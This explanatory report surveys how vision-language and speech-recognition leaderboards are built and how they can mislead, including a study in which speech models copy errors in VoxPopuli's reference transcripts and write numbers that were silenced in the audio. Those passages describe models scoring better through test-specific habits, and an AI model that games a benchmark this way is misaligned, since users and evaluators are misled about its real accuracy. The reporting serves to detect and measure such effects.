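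*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a more demanding check. The designer divides the test questions into several parts, trains a model on the text and answers of all but one, and tests it on the part left out, repeating this until each part has been left out once. A high score means that the wording alone contains patterns a model can learn. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat the leading VLMs and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

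Two other 2026 studies suggest that the problem varies greatly by subject. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) covers ten domains and reports that at least one of five commercial models answered 46.1% of questions correctly without the picture. The accuracy gained from the picture ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across the domains. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah (2026) tested 14 VLMs on 19,004 examples, some with unrelated, blank or noisy pictures, and found that 57.3–75.0% of the time they gave confident answers without relevant visual evidence. This second figure measures failure to decline, which matters to a user whose upload has failed, but it doesn't show how many benchmark points a model earned without using the picture.

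### Filtered, fresh and private tests

Benchmark designers have responded by filtering out questions that models can answer without the picture. MMStar started with 22,401 questions from six existing benchmarks. Its designers kept the 11,607 that no more than two of eight language models could answer from the text alone, and three experts then helped select the final 1,500. Text-only models scored between 7.2% and 26.4% on these, compared with 24.6% for random choice. Liu and colleagues filtered MMBench in a similar way, and a text-only GPT-4 then scored 2.9% under CircularEval.

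Models may still have seen the questions that remain after filtering. Four of MMStar's six sources are MMBench, MMMU, AI2D and MathVista, which are also in the Open VLM average. A model that trained on leaked questions from those four could also score higher on MMStar, so the eight scores aren't fully independent.

Filters also become outdated as newer models appear. *MMMU-Pro* (2024) revised MMMU, removing questions that text-only models could answer, either because the picture wasn't needed or because the options contained clues. Two years later, the newer models in Asadi and colleagues' study answered nearly half of the remaining questions without seeing the pictures.

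Fresh questions keep a test ahead of the models' training data for a while. Zhang and colleagues built LiveBench from screenshots of more than 60 news sites and of forums such as Reddit, and it is updated regularly. A model extracts the text and important pictures from each page as raw material for questions. The drawback is that scores from different months come from different questions. *MMBench-Live* (2026) also presents a benchmark that changes continuously.

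Another option is to keep the questions private. OpenCompass has done this with a newer set of tests, and Duan and colleagues published results up to February 2026 in a revision of their report. These are six of the top ten models.

| Model | Average | General perception | Spatial | Infographics | Reasoning | Creation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.6 | 74.0 | 38.5 | 76.0 | 66.3 | 78.7 |
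| Qwen3.5-397B | 65.4 | 73.0 | 41.5 | 75.0 | 63.8 | 75.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.1 | 63.0 | 42.0 | 67.0 | 58.1 | 90.1 |
| SenseNova-V6.5-Pro | 55.6 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 58.0 | 51.3 | 89.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.2 | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.0 | 51.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.6 | 46.0 | 31.5 | 58.0 | 45.6 | 82.6 |

The top scores on these tests are still far below the maximum, especially on spatial understanding, where no model scored above 42. But outsiders can't inspect the questions. GPT-5.4 is 28 points behind Gemini on general perception, and readers can't tell whether it is that much worse at perception, refused some questions or ran at a lower resolution.

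### Saturation and the missing frontier models

By September 2025, the top ten models scored nearly the same on two of the eight public benchmarks, with ranges of 2.1 points on MMBench and 4.1 on AI2D. These two tests still make up a quarter of the average but do little to separate the leaders. MMMU, MM-Vet and OCRBench, with ranges of 14 to 19 points, have much more influence on the ranking.

Strong results on the public tests can also come from narrow strengths. BlueLM-2.6-3B, a model with three billion parameters, ranked eighth. It beat GPT-5 on MMStar (80.1 to 75.7) and narrowly on MathVista (82.3 to 81.9), but was 19.4 points behind on MMMU. This pattern could come from training aimed at the kinds of question in MMStar and MathVista, or from leaked test items, and readers can't tell which from the scores.

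Harder tests of the same skills still separate models. On OpenCompass's separate leaderboard for visual reasoning, GPT-5 scored 81.9% on MathVista in November 2025 but only 60.9% on DynaMath, which was the highest DynaMath score in the top ten. 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on newly written questions for *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告*, a University of Hong Kong report on image understanding. They similarly found that basic recognition is now mature, while advanced reasoning and aesthetic judgment still distinguish the models.

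The Open VLM Leaderboard was still online in July 2026, when OpenCompass listed it beside newer boards for reasoning, spatial understanding and video. But the published rankings don't show that it has kept up with the newest models. Even in the 2026 revision of Duan and colleagues' report, the general top ten stops at September 2025, with GPT-5 as OpenAI's newest entry. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 appear only in the private test results.

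## The Open ASR Leaderboard: word errors, speed and private recordings

The Open ASR Leaderboard ranks speech recognizers by their average word error rate. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, launched it in September 2023. Srivastav and colleagues, who maintain the board, counted 86 systems from 26 organizations on March 27, 2026. Of these, 74 were open models that anyone can download and run, and the rest were commercial services.

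### Three tracks

The main track uses English clips of up to 30 seconds. That is the most audio Whisper can process at once, and about a third of the open models build on Whisper. A second track covers German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. The third uses longer English recordings, which many models have to process in pieces.

| Track | Test set | Hours | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short English | LibriSpeech clean | 5.4 | Audiobooks |
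| | LibriSpeech other | 5.1 | Noisier audiobooks |
| | GigaSpeech | 40 | Audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube |
| | TED-LIUM | 3 | TED talks |
| | VoxPopuli | 5 | European Parliament |
| | SPGISpeech | 100 | Financial meetings |
| | Earnings22 (part) | 5 | Company earnings calls |
| | AMI | 9 | Meetings |
| Five languages | CoVoST-2 | 5.3–23 per language | Read sentences |
| | FLEURS | 2.0–3.5 per language | Read Wikipedia text |
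| | MLS (no German) | 0.8–6.3 per language | Audiobooks |
| Long English | TED-LIUM | 3 | TED talks |
| | Earnings21 | 39 | Company earnings calls |
| | Earnings22 | 119 | Company earnings calls |
| | CORAAL | 159 | Interviews in African American English |

Each set counts equally, so the two LibriSpeech sets make up a quarter of the short English average but only 6% of the audio. The five-language track contains only speech that people read aloud, with no meetings or phone calls. Its error rates are lower than those on the English tracks, but this doesn't mean that recognizers handle French better than English.

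By March 2026, developers had added 56 models through 29 submissions. Each submission included scripts, which the maintainers reran. NVIDIA made 18 of the 86 systems, more than any other organization, and three of the paper's nine authors work there. Oh criticizes AI leaderboards in general for lacking independent governance and conflict-of-interest policies. On this board, outsiders can check the public scores by rerunning the scripts, but they have less control over which recordings count toward the scores.

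### Normalizing the text

Some recognizers write "seven" and others "7", and only some produce capitals and punctuation. The reference transcripts vary in the same ways. The leaderboard's software therefore standardizes both the recognizer's output and the reference transcript before counting errors, using rules that closely follow Whisper's.

Suppose the reference is "Um, the Harbour Club opens at seven tonight, not eight." and a recognizer outputs "the harbor club opened at 7 tonight not 8". The table applies the rules one at a time to both texts.

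| Rule | Effect | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Um," is missing and six other words don't match | 7/10 = 70% |
| Remove capitals | "Club" matches | 6/10 = 60% |
| Remove punctuation | "tonight" matches | 5/10 = 50% |
| Remove fillers | "um" disappears from the reference | 4/9 = 44% |
| Use American spelling | "harbour" becomes "harbor" | 3/9 = 33% |
| Write numbers as digits | "seven" and "eight" match | 1/9 = 11% |

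The remaining error, "opened" for "opens", is the only word the recognizer really got wrong.

The same rules hide differences that matter to some users. A recognizer that adds punctuation and capital letters gets the same score as one that produces the same words without them, although a subtitling company would have to pay someone to fix the second transcript. A linguist who needs every "um" can't tell from the score whether a model keeps them.

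The rules remove fillers but leave repeated words and false starts. Suppose a speaker says, "We, we will, we should raise the forecast." If the reference includes every word, a recognizer that tidies this to "We should raise the forecast" makes three deletions in eight words, for a WER of 38%. If the reference is the tidy version, a recognizer that writes down every word makes three insertions in five words, for a WER of 60%. The references for AMI keep these disfluencies and those for SPGISpeech don't, so neither style matches the references in every dataset. Srivastav and colleagues suggest separate tasks for word-for-word and tidied transcripts.

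Some newer models let the user choose the transcription style. *Rumble-2-Flash* ('t Hart, 2026) describes an open model with settings for fillers, repeated words, and whether numbers appear as digits or words. Such a model's score depends partly on the settings in the submitted script.

These rules cover only the variations that their writers expected. Because the rules began with Whisper, a recognizer whose transcripts follow different conventions may lose points for text that a reader would accept.

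Other languages need different rules. QCRI's *ASR Leaderboard*, which covers Arabic and English, removes Arabic diacritics and treats variants of the letter alef as the same letter. It also keeps apostrophes in English contractions.

A list of rules may not be enough for some languages. Voice of India (2026) argues that WER relies on each word having one accepted spelling and each sentence being in one language, and that Indian languages meet neither condition. For example, a Hindi speaker may use the English word "doctor", which a transcriber can write in Latin letters or in Hindi script. If the reference has only one version, the other counts as an error.

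Collecting several transcripts of every recording would help, but it is expensive. When Hugging Face added Hindi to the board, it used a lattice, a transcript that stores the acceptable alternatives at each point in the sentence. If three words each have two accepted spellings, one lattice covers all eight versions of the sentence. Bezzam, Banga and colleagues score Hindi with a version of WER that accepts these alternatives (*The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*).

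### Measuring speed

The board also reports each open model's speed as an inverse real-time factor:

$$\text{RTFx} = \frac{\text{duration of the audio}}{\text{time taken to transcribe it}}$$

A model with an RTFx of 525 transcribes an hour of audio in about 7 seconds. At 3,390, it takes about one second.

The maintainers time every model on an NVIDIA A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, processing 64 clips at once, or fewer if the model is too large. RTFx therefore measures how much audio a busy server can process, which matters to a company with a large archive. It is a poor guide to how long one person dictating a message will wait for the text. The figures also won't hold on other hardware, and on a phone even the models' speed ranking could change.

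Commercial services have no RTFx because they run on their owners' computers. The maintainers can't run them on the A100, and timings taken over the internet would also reflect the company's hardware and the network connection. A buyer therefore can't use the board to compare the speed of a commercial service with that of an open model.

### Results in March 2026

Cohere's Transcribe, an open model, had the lowest error rate on short English clips, at 5.42%. Zoom's commercial Scribe v1 followed at 5.47%. The next table shows how these two and seven other systems did on all three tracks. A dash marks a figure missing from Srivastav and colleagues' summary tables.

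| System | Open | Short English WER | Five-language WER | Long English WER | RTFx, short English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | Yes | 5.42% | 3.83% | 9.73% | 525 |
| Zoom Scribe v1 | No | 5.47% | – | – | – |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | Yes | 5.63% | – | 11.2% | 418 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | No | 5.83% | 2.67% | 7.32% | – |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | Yes | 6.05% | – | – | 3,390 |
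| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | No | 6.21% | 3.23% | 8.34% | – |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | Yes | 6.32% | 4.81% | 10.7% | 3,330 |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | No | 6.91% | 4.29% | 8.80% | – |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | Yes | 7.44% | 4.81% | 11.2% | 146 |

Parakeet v2 ranked tenth on short English recordings. It was more than six times as fast as the leader and made about six more errors per thousand words, which is probably a good trade for someone with years of recordings to search.

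The difference in speed comes largely from how the models produce text. An encoder turns the sound into numerical features, and a decoder then turns the features into words. Transcribe's decoder produces one piece of a word at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it. Parakeet's decoder also predicts how long each piece lasts, so it can skip ahead through the recording. CTC decoders are simpler still and predict the text for every moment of the recording at once. NVIDIA's FastConformer CTC Large reached an RTFx of 6,400, with an error rate of 8.96%. The most accurate CTC model ranked only 34th.

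ElevenLabs was seventh on short English and first on the other two tracks. Commercial services took the top four places on long recordings, and Transcribe, in fifth, was the best open model. Srivastav and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest the companies may have tuned their systems for this kind of material. A service may also have better methods for splitting a long recording and joining the results.

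Long recordings can also slow a model down. Canary Qwen's RTFx fell from 418 on short clips to 16.1 on long recordings, so it needs nearly four minutes to transcribe an hour of audio. Parakeet CTC 1.1B's RTFx stayed at about 2,800.

Covering more languages seems to reduce accuracy in English slightly. Parakeet v3 handles 25 languages and has an English error rate 0.27 points higher than v2, which handles only English. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, which covers more than 1,600 languages, ranked 53rd on short English recordings but sixth in the published five-language table.

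### When the tests change

A model's scores may not be comparable across dates. In November 2025, Srivastav and colleagues reported long-recording error rates of 6.43% for Whisper Large v3 and 6.68% for Parakeet CTC 1.1B. By March 2026 the figures were 11.2% and 12.9%. The speeds were the same, so the models probably hadn't changed. But the leaderboard had grown from 11 datasets to 12, and the new one was probably CORAAL. If nothing else changed, the models' error rates on the added dataset were about 25% and 32%.

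Something similar seems to have happened on the short English track. In December 2026, *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Cohere's new model had an average error rate of 4.39%, behind only two commercial services. The article gives 6.26% for the original Transcribe, which had 5.42% in March, probably because the maintainers have changed which tests go into the average. The new model therefore improves on the original by about 1.9 points, but comparing its score with the March table would show an improvement of only about 1.0 point.

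### The private recordings

Anyone can download the public test sets, so developers can train on them or look for training data that closely resembles them. Either can raise a model's score without making the model better at transcribing other speech. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* (Lebryk, 2026) set out to measure this effect. The maintainers include at least one test set in each track whose license forbids commercial use, which should discourage companies from training on it, but only if they respect the license.

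In May 2026 the leaderboard's maintainers added eleven private sets, or splits, with about 30 hours of English speech from two data vendors. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) lists the contents of the sets.

| Vendor | Scripted speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Appen | Australian, Canadian, Indian and American, 5.4 hours | Indian and American, 4.7 hours |
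| DataoceanAI | American and British, 4.9 hours | American and British, 14.8 hours |

Developers submit a model and its public results as before. The maintainers check those results, run the private tests and ask the developers to confirm the scores. When the model is open, the private recordings stay with the maintainers. To test a commercial service, the maintainers presumably have to send the audio to the company's servers, but they can withhold the reference transcripts.

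The board publishes five private averages for each model: overall, scripted, conversational, American and non-American. The overall figure gives the two vendors equal weight, so Appen's ten hours count as much as DataoceanAI's twenty. Hugging Face withholds the scores on individual splits so that developers can't target a particular vendor or accent. A developer who saw a poor result on Appen's Indian conversations, for example, could buy similar recordings and train on them. But this also hides information users need. A call center in Mumbai gets only a non-American average, where good results on British and Australian speech could mask a poor one on Indian speech.

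Both vendors also sell speech data to companies that train recognizers. Wei Chu, a researcher, raised this in a comment on Hugging Face's announcement and urged caution about mixing private data into the evaluation. Chu added that many good open datasets go unused because their creators have no sales teams.

The maintainers agreed about the risk and said that was why they leave the private sets out of the default average. Users can choose to include them. Hugging Face has asked both vendors not to give the test recordings to clients, but it acknowledges that training on similar data from the same vendor could still help. It argues that using two vendors balances out this advantage, which works only if a developer bought from just one of them. The maintainers also pointed out that anyone can propose an open dataset through the project's public code page.

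Leaving the private sets out of the default ranking keeps the vendors' customers from gaining an advantage in it. But that ranking, which most visitors see first, still depends entirely on recordings that developers can download.

### How the ranks move

Appen (2026) reported how the ranking changed when the private sets were switched on. IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 2B, which had led the default table with 5.33%, dropped to second, and Zoom Scribe v1 rose from fourth to first with an average of 6.24%. Zoom's original fourth place is a little uncertain, because Appen's list of the public top five doesn't include Zoom.

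The ranking changes more on the private recordings alone. Qwen3 ASR 1.7B led with a word error rate of 8.46%, followed by AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro with 8.81% and Zoom with 9.12%. On the public short English track in March, the Qwen model had tied for fifth and AssemblyAI was outside the top ten. The private recordings affect the main table's ranking less because only two of the ten columns it averages are private, one scripted and one conversational.

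Appen says these shifts expose models whose public scores overstate how well they generalize. That is possible, but the private sets also contain different accents and a lot of spontaneous conversation. A model could drop because it is weak on those accents or on conversation, even if its developers never tuned it to the public tests. Appen also has a commercial interest in the value of private data.

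### Whose English?

*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), a benchmark for African-accented English, criticizes the board's public sets for consisting mainly of North American and British speech. Earnings22 is a partial exception because it was built to test accents, but the short English track uses only 5 of the dataset's 119 hours.

In November, Bezzam (2026) announced two more accents in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*. Bezzam and colleagues describe Indian English and Hindi sets with 4,888 speakers from hundreds of districts. Some of the recordings are public and others are private. No speaker appears in both groups, so a model can't do well on the private recordings just because its developers trained it on the same voices.

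Researchers can break down a model's average score if each recording is labeled with details such as region, age and type of phone. Bezzam and colleagues found that models with nearly identical overall scores on Indian English can differ substantially on speakers from particular regions. For a company serving one part of India, that difference could matter more than the models' overall ranks.

### Errors that matter to a user

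WER gives every error the same weight, so a wrong digit in a phone number counts no more than a wrong "the". A newer test on the board, Voice Code Bench, measures some of the errors that matter most. The company Besimple built it from 300 recordings of workplace speech, in which annotators marked 1,482 values such as phone numbers, file paths and command-line options. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, checks whether each value can be recovered from the transcript. The maintainers use a fixed version of this model so that changes to it won't shift the scores.

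*Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) compares two models with error rates near 10% on these recordings. Whisper Large v3 preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 preserved 78.81%, a difference of about 126 values. Each recording contains about five values. If errors were independent, Whisper would get all five right in about 51% of recordings and Parakeet in about 30%. Errors probably cluster in difficult recordings, so the true shares may be higher.

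The judge accepts a value that the transcript spells out unambiguously, such as a command option with its dashes written as words. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that software can use the transcript directly, because a program may need the exact characters.

In the March table, by contrast, Parakeet v3 looked like the better choice. On short English, it had a lower error rate than Whisper (6.32% against 7.44%) and was more than twenty times as fast. Whisper may still be better for a voice assistant that has to take down phone numbers or file paths.

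## Speech recognizers that adapt to the test

A lower word error rate can come from better transcription or from behavior that helps only on a particular test. To separate the two, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, gave eleven open models recordings in which the audio doesn't support the benchmark's reference transcript. A model that still matches the reference far more often than chance must be relying on something other than the words in question. Lebryk and colleagues use the term "benchmark optimization" for score gains that come from such features of the test.

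The researchers work at Hume AI, which sells voice AI. They used VoxPopuli's parliamentary speeches and LibriSpeech's audiobooks, which supplied three of the eight test sets in the Open ASR Leaderboard's short English average in March 2026. For comparison, they collected new recordings from the same sources, all made after the models' training data ended. These were parliamentary speeches from June 2026 and audiobooks read by 14 people who had only recently started recording for LibriVox, the volunteer project behind LibriSpeech.

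### Copying errors in the reference

VoxPopuli's reference transcripts contain many mistakes. In one case the speaker says "in a role" and the reference has "in a position". A recognizer that writes "position" scores better than one that correctly writes "role". The first probe measures how often recognizers reproduce such mistakes.

To find the mistakes, Lebryk and colleagues used four of the eleven models, chosen because their output closely matched the sounds in the audio. The researchers counted an error wherever all four models made the same correction to the reference. They found 1,113 errors in 745 test clips, of which 586 were wrong words and the rest were missing or extra words. These errors affect about 40% of all clips and 3% of all words in the references.

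It is odd to have a panel of models judge other models and its own members, so Lebryk and colleagues scored each member only on errors that the other three had flagged. They also compared the panel's list of errors with corrections that human annotators had made for Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The annotators had found 93% of the errors on the panel's list.

The next table shows how often each model copied the mistake in the reference.

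| Model | VoxPopuli, panel's errors | VoxPopuli, annotators' errors | New parliamentary recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 52% | 12% |
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | 23% | 41% | 15% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 21% | 42% | 12% |
| Higgs Audio v3 8B | 21% | 39% | 17% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 38% | 19% |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 18% | 38% | 12% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 9% | 19% | 9% |
| Moonshine Streaming | 6% | 14% | 10% |
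| Voxtral Mini 3B | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 2% | 8% | 7% |

The models rank in nearly the same order when scored on the annotators' corrections, so the panel didn't cause the split between the top six and the rest. The rates are higher on the annotators' list, possibly because the panel flags a mistake only when four models have transcribed the passage correctly, which favors the clearest audio.

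The top six are also the six models with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%. The other five are all at 6.5% or above. Part of this link arises because copying a mistake in the reference lowers the measured error rate. If 3% of reference words are wrong, copying 30% of them instead of 2% lowers a model's error rate by about 0.8 points on VoxPopuli, or 0.1 points on an average of eight test sets. In the March table, Cohere Transcribe led Zoom's Scribe by 0.05 points and Whisper by 2.02. Copying VoxPopuli's mistakes could therefore have decided first place, but it explains very little of Cohere's lead over Whisper. This estimate covers only the panel's list and one test set.

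Because the reference transcripts contain mistakes, even a perfect transcriber would have an error rate of about 3% on VoxPopuli. Any model that scores below that must be reproducing some of those mistakes.

The difference between the two groups nearly disappears on the new recordings. The top six models copied an average of 22% of errors on VoxPopuli and the other five copied 5%, but on new speeches, whose official transcripts contain the same kinds of mistake, the averages were 14.5% and 10.7%. Four of the five low-copying models copied more on the new recordings, so the mistakes there may have been harder to avoid. The narrower gap is therefore better evidence than any one model's rise or fall. Among the top six, only Phi-4 copied at almost the same rate on old and new speeches.

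### "Thank you, Mr President"

VoxPopuli's reference transcripts routinely leave out a speaker's opening thanks. In one clip, the speaker begins with "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference starts at "Mr President". Six of the eleven models, the same six as before, also left out "Thank you".

Lebryk and colleagues then used a text-to-speech system to produce the full sentence, including "Thank you", in cloned and generic voices. With a clone of the original speaker's voice, Parakeet included the "Thank you" and the other five still omitted it. With a clone of someone who spoke in parliament after the models' training ended, only Phi-4 omitted it. With a generic voice, all eleven models included it, according to Lebryk. Parakeet's punctuation also changed with the voice. It wrote "Mr" without a period, as VoxPopuli does, for the clone of the original speaker, and "Mr." for the clone of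 the newer speaker.

The six models can evidently transcribe the phrase. On a set of similar clips (about 18, judging by the rounding of the results), they included the thanks at most 6% of the time, but when the researchers cut the audio down to the opening words, they included it between 67% and 100% of the time. Two of the six, Granite and Phi-4, can also translate. Neither included the thanks in its English transcripts of the full clips, but when asked for a Spanish translation of the same audio, Granite included it 39% of the time and Phi-4 61%.

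### Writing a number that nobody can hear

For the second probe, Lebryk and colleagues silenced a number in the recording and checked whether the model wrote it anyway. They removed an extra 120 milliseconds on each side in case any trace of the word remained, and silenced every other mention of the same number in the clip.

One VoxPopuli speaker describes a committee that voted on more than 1,600 amendments to the 2011 draft budget. When "2011" was silenced, one of the eleven models still wrote it. The clip's reference transcript mistakenly reads "more than 1 amendments". Four models reproduced this error as "1" or "one", although "one thousand six hundred" was still audible.

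On LibriSpeech, some of the strongest models wrote the silenced number roughly 30–40% of the time. On VoxPopuli, Cohere did so 27% of the time, Higgs 15% and Canary 14%. For the 62 numbers that were hardest to guess without audio, the rates rose to 36%, 23% and 24%, so easy guesses don't account for the result. That subset is small, though, and 36% of it is only about 22 numbers.

The comparison with new parliamentary recordings, which used a different selection of clips, provides evidence of adaptation to the test mainly for Cohere. Its rate fell from 18.5% on VoxPopuli to 7.4% on the new speeches. No other model's rate fell by more than about 3.5 points, and Canary's and Granite's rose slightly. Whisper, which copied the fewest mistakes in the first probe, had the second-highest rate on VoxPopuli in this comparison, at 8.3%.

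A model can sometimes recover a missing number legitimately. Someone who knows that a speech dates from 2010 could guess which year's draft budget it is about. To separate the contribution of the recording from what the model would write with no sound at all, Lebryk and colleagues define a measure they call audio lift:

$$\lambda(r) = \frac{\log p(r \mid x) - \log p(r \mid x_{\emptyset})}{|r|}$$

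Here r is the reference text for the silenced stretch, x is the recording with that stretch silenced, and $x_{\emptyset}$ is a completely silent recording. p is the probability the model gives to r, and the model receives the same surrounding text with both recordings. Dividing by |r|, the number of characters in r, makes long and short numbers comparable. Suppose a model gives "2011" a probability of 0.3% when the whole recording is silent and 30% when only the year is missing. The ratio is 100, its natural logarithm is 4.6, and the lift is 4.6 / 4 = 1.15.

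The other words in the recording can narrow down the number, so a positive lift is not suspicious in itself. But if the same sentence produces a lower lift in a different voice, the words can't explain the difference. The table gives the average lift over 115 sentences from VoxPopuli.

| Model | Original recording | Clone of a VoxPopuli speaker | Clone of a new parliamentary speaker | Generic voice |
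|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 1.52 | 1.26 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Higgs Audio v3 8B | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.01 |

For a four-digit number, Cohere's average lift would make the right answer about 440 times as likely with the original recording and about 9 times as likely with a generic voice. Whisper's lift rose with the synthetic voices, so artificial speech is unlikely to have caused the drop in Cohere's.

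Lebryk and colleagues say the lift of the first four models in the table collapses toward zero on generic voices. That fits Higgs but overstates the result for Canary, whose lift of 0.77 with a generic voice is still higher than Whisper's with the original recordings. Much of Canary's ability to fill in numbers seems to come from the words around the gap. Granite, which copied many mistakes in the first probe, shows almost no lift.

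### Choosing between spellings

The third probe uses pairs of spellings that sound the same, so the audio doesn't indicate which one the reference uses. VoxPopuli's references always have "Mr", while LibriSpeech's have "Mister". LibriSpeech also has "anyone" in some references and the older "any one" in others.

A model that always writes "Mr" would match every VoxPopuli reference by luck, so Lebryk and colleagues calculate how often the model matches each form and report the lower figure as the switch rate. If a model writes "Mr" in 95% of the places where the reference does, and "Mister" in 80% of the places where the reference does, its switch rate is 80%. A model that always uses the same form scores 0%, and one that picks at random scores at most about 50%.

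Six of the eleven models were significantly above 50% on "Mr" versus "Mister", and some reached about 90%. Eight were above 50% on "anyone" versus "any one". For a clip with the reference "we should not shoot any one", six models wrote "any one". For another clip, about a captain who lived before people understood the word "camouflage", nine wrote "anyone".

It is easier to find an innocent explanation for these results than for a copied mistake. A sentence about the history of the word "camouflage" probably comes from a fairly modern book, and a model that has learned how older authors spelled could choose the right form from the wording alone. Wording also distinguishes a parliamentary speech from a novel. The probe shows that many models adapt their spelling to the source, but it is weaker evidence that they identify the source by how the recording sounds. Where the leaderboard's text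 normalization merges two spellings before scoring, choosing the right one doesn't improve the score.

The probes don't all flag the same models. Phi-4 copied 19% of VoxPopuli's mistakes but never wrote "Mister", so its switch rate on that pair was zero. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), which includes an earlier version of these tests, also found that different probes flagged overlapping but not identical groups of models.

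### What sets off the copying

If something in the surrounding audio makes a model copy the reference, changing that audio should change the result even when the disputed words stay the same. Lebryk and colleagues tested this in several ways, and the table shows the share of VoxPopuli mistakes that each model copied. A dash means the study gives no result.

| Model | Full clip | Cut to a few words | Conversation added | Internal direction removed |
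|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 13% | 6% | 4% |
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | 23% | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 21% | 12% | 20% | 14% |
| Higgs Audio v3 8B | 21% | 12% | 3% | – |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 9% | 5% | 20% |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 18% | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 2% | 5% | 2% | – |

The shortened clips contained only the disputed words, one word on either side, and a quarter-second of extra audio at each end. The six high-copying models copied about half as many mistakes as before. Whisper's rate rose to 5%, so some of the remaining errors probably occur because fragments are hard to transcribe.

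Adding audio had a larger effect. When the researchers left each clip intact and attached eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end, Cohere's copying fell from 30% to 6%. Attaching eight seconds from another VoxPopuli recording had no such effect, so the extra length wasn't the cause. Only Granite was unaffected by the conversation.

The reverse experiment had a weaker effect. Lebryk and colleagues took sentences read in cloned voices of new parliamentary speakers, which the models had mostly transcribed correctly, and added VoxPopuli audio to the end. In five of the six models, copying was 4 to 10 points higher than when other speech was added. With generic voices, only two models showed any increase, and it was under 2 points. VoxPopuli audio at the end of a clip therefore does not produce the full effect on its own.

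Tests with background noise showed that the models rely on different cues. Moderate noise cut Canary's copying rate from 22% to 3% and Parakeet's from 17% to 4%, while overall accuracy barely changed. Cohere's copying rate stayed at 29%.

The last column of the table comes from an experiment on the numerical features inside the models' encoders. Lebryk and colleagues took 22 of the new parliamentary clips and made two versions of each, one followed by five seconds of VoxPopuli and the other by five seconds of an audiobook. They averaged the features over only the original clip in each version, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the encoder's feature space that captures how VoxPopuli-like surroundings change the representation of the same words.

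Removing that direction from a single layer nearly eliminated copying in Cohere, Canary and Parakeet, and reduced it in Granite. Removing a random direction had no effect. The steered models scored worse against VoxPopuli's references, but their error rates against the panel's corrected transcripts fell by 25–40%. This is the study's best evidence that copying makes the models less accurate on the test recordings while raising their scores.

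The researchers also added the direction while the models transcribed generic voices. Copying rose from 1% to 11% in Canary, from 2% to 7% in Cohere, from 1% to 5% in Parakeet and from 2% to 4% in Granite. The direction had no effect on Phi-4 in either experiment, perhaps because Phi-4's copying originates in the decoder. In Higgs, a change strong enough to affect copying also garbled the transcripts.

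### Memory, convention or tuning

A model could learn these habits by training on the test clips or on VoxPopuli's official training set, which is provided for developers to use and has the same sources and transcription habits as the test set. In either case, the developer may or may not have been trying to raise the score.

*Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (Akeret, 2026) gives examples of both routes. The description of Michaud's 2024 recognizer lists a 13-hour collection called the All Swiss German Dialects Test Set among its training and evaluation data. Another system had a reported word error rate of 12.1% on a different test after training on about 1,033 hours of speech, 502 of them from the group that created the test. None of the test sentences appeared in that training data, but its transcripts followed the same conventions as the test's.

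For VoxPopuli, the probes are evidence against the simplest kind of memorization, in which a model recognizes a particular recording and reproduces its transcript. Most of the clones in the study used a different test speaker's voice from the original clip, and they still triggered much of the copying. But the clones used the test's own sentences, so a model that had memorized the transcripts could still be reproducing them when the audio sounded like VoxPopuli.

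Overlap between training and test speakers doesn't explain the results either. In the version of VoxPopuli on Hugging Face, 40% of test speakers also appear in the training set. The high-copying models reproduced 22% of the mistakes in those speakers' clips and 26% in everyone else's. The cue must be something that many VoxPopuli recordings share, such as the microphones, the room or the file processing.

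Most of this evidence fits the explanation that the models learned a habit from the training set. That would explain why they drop an opening "thank you", even for speakers they have never encountered, and why they stop doing so when a clip ends with ordinary conversation. The amount of training data also fits. Most of the models that copied often trained on less than a million hours of speech, so VoxPopuli may have made up a larger share of their training data. Qwen3-ASR, which copied far less, trained on 40 million hours.

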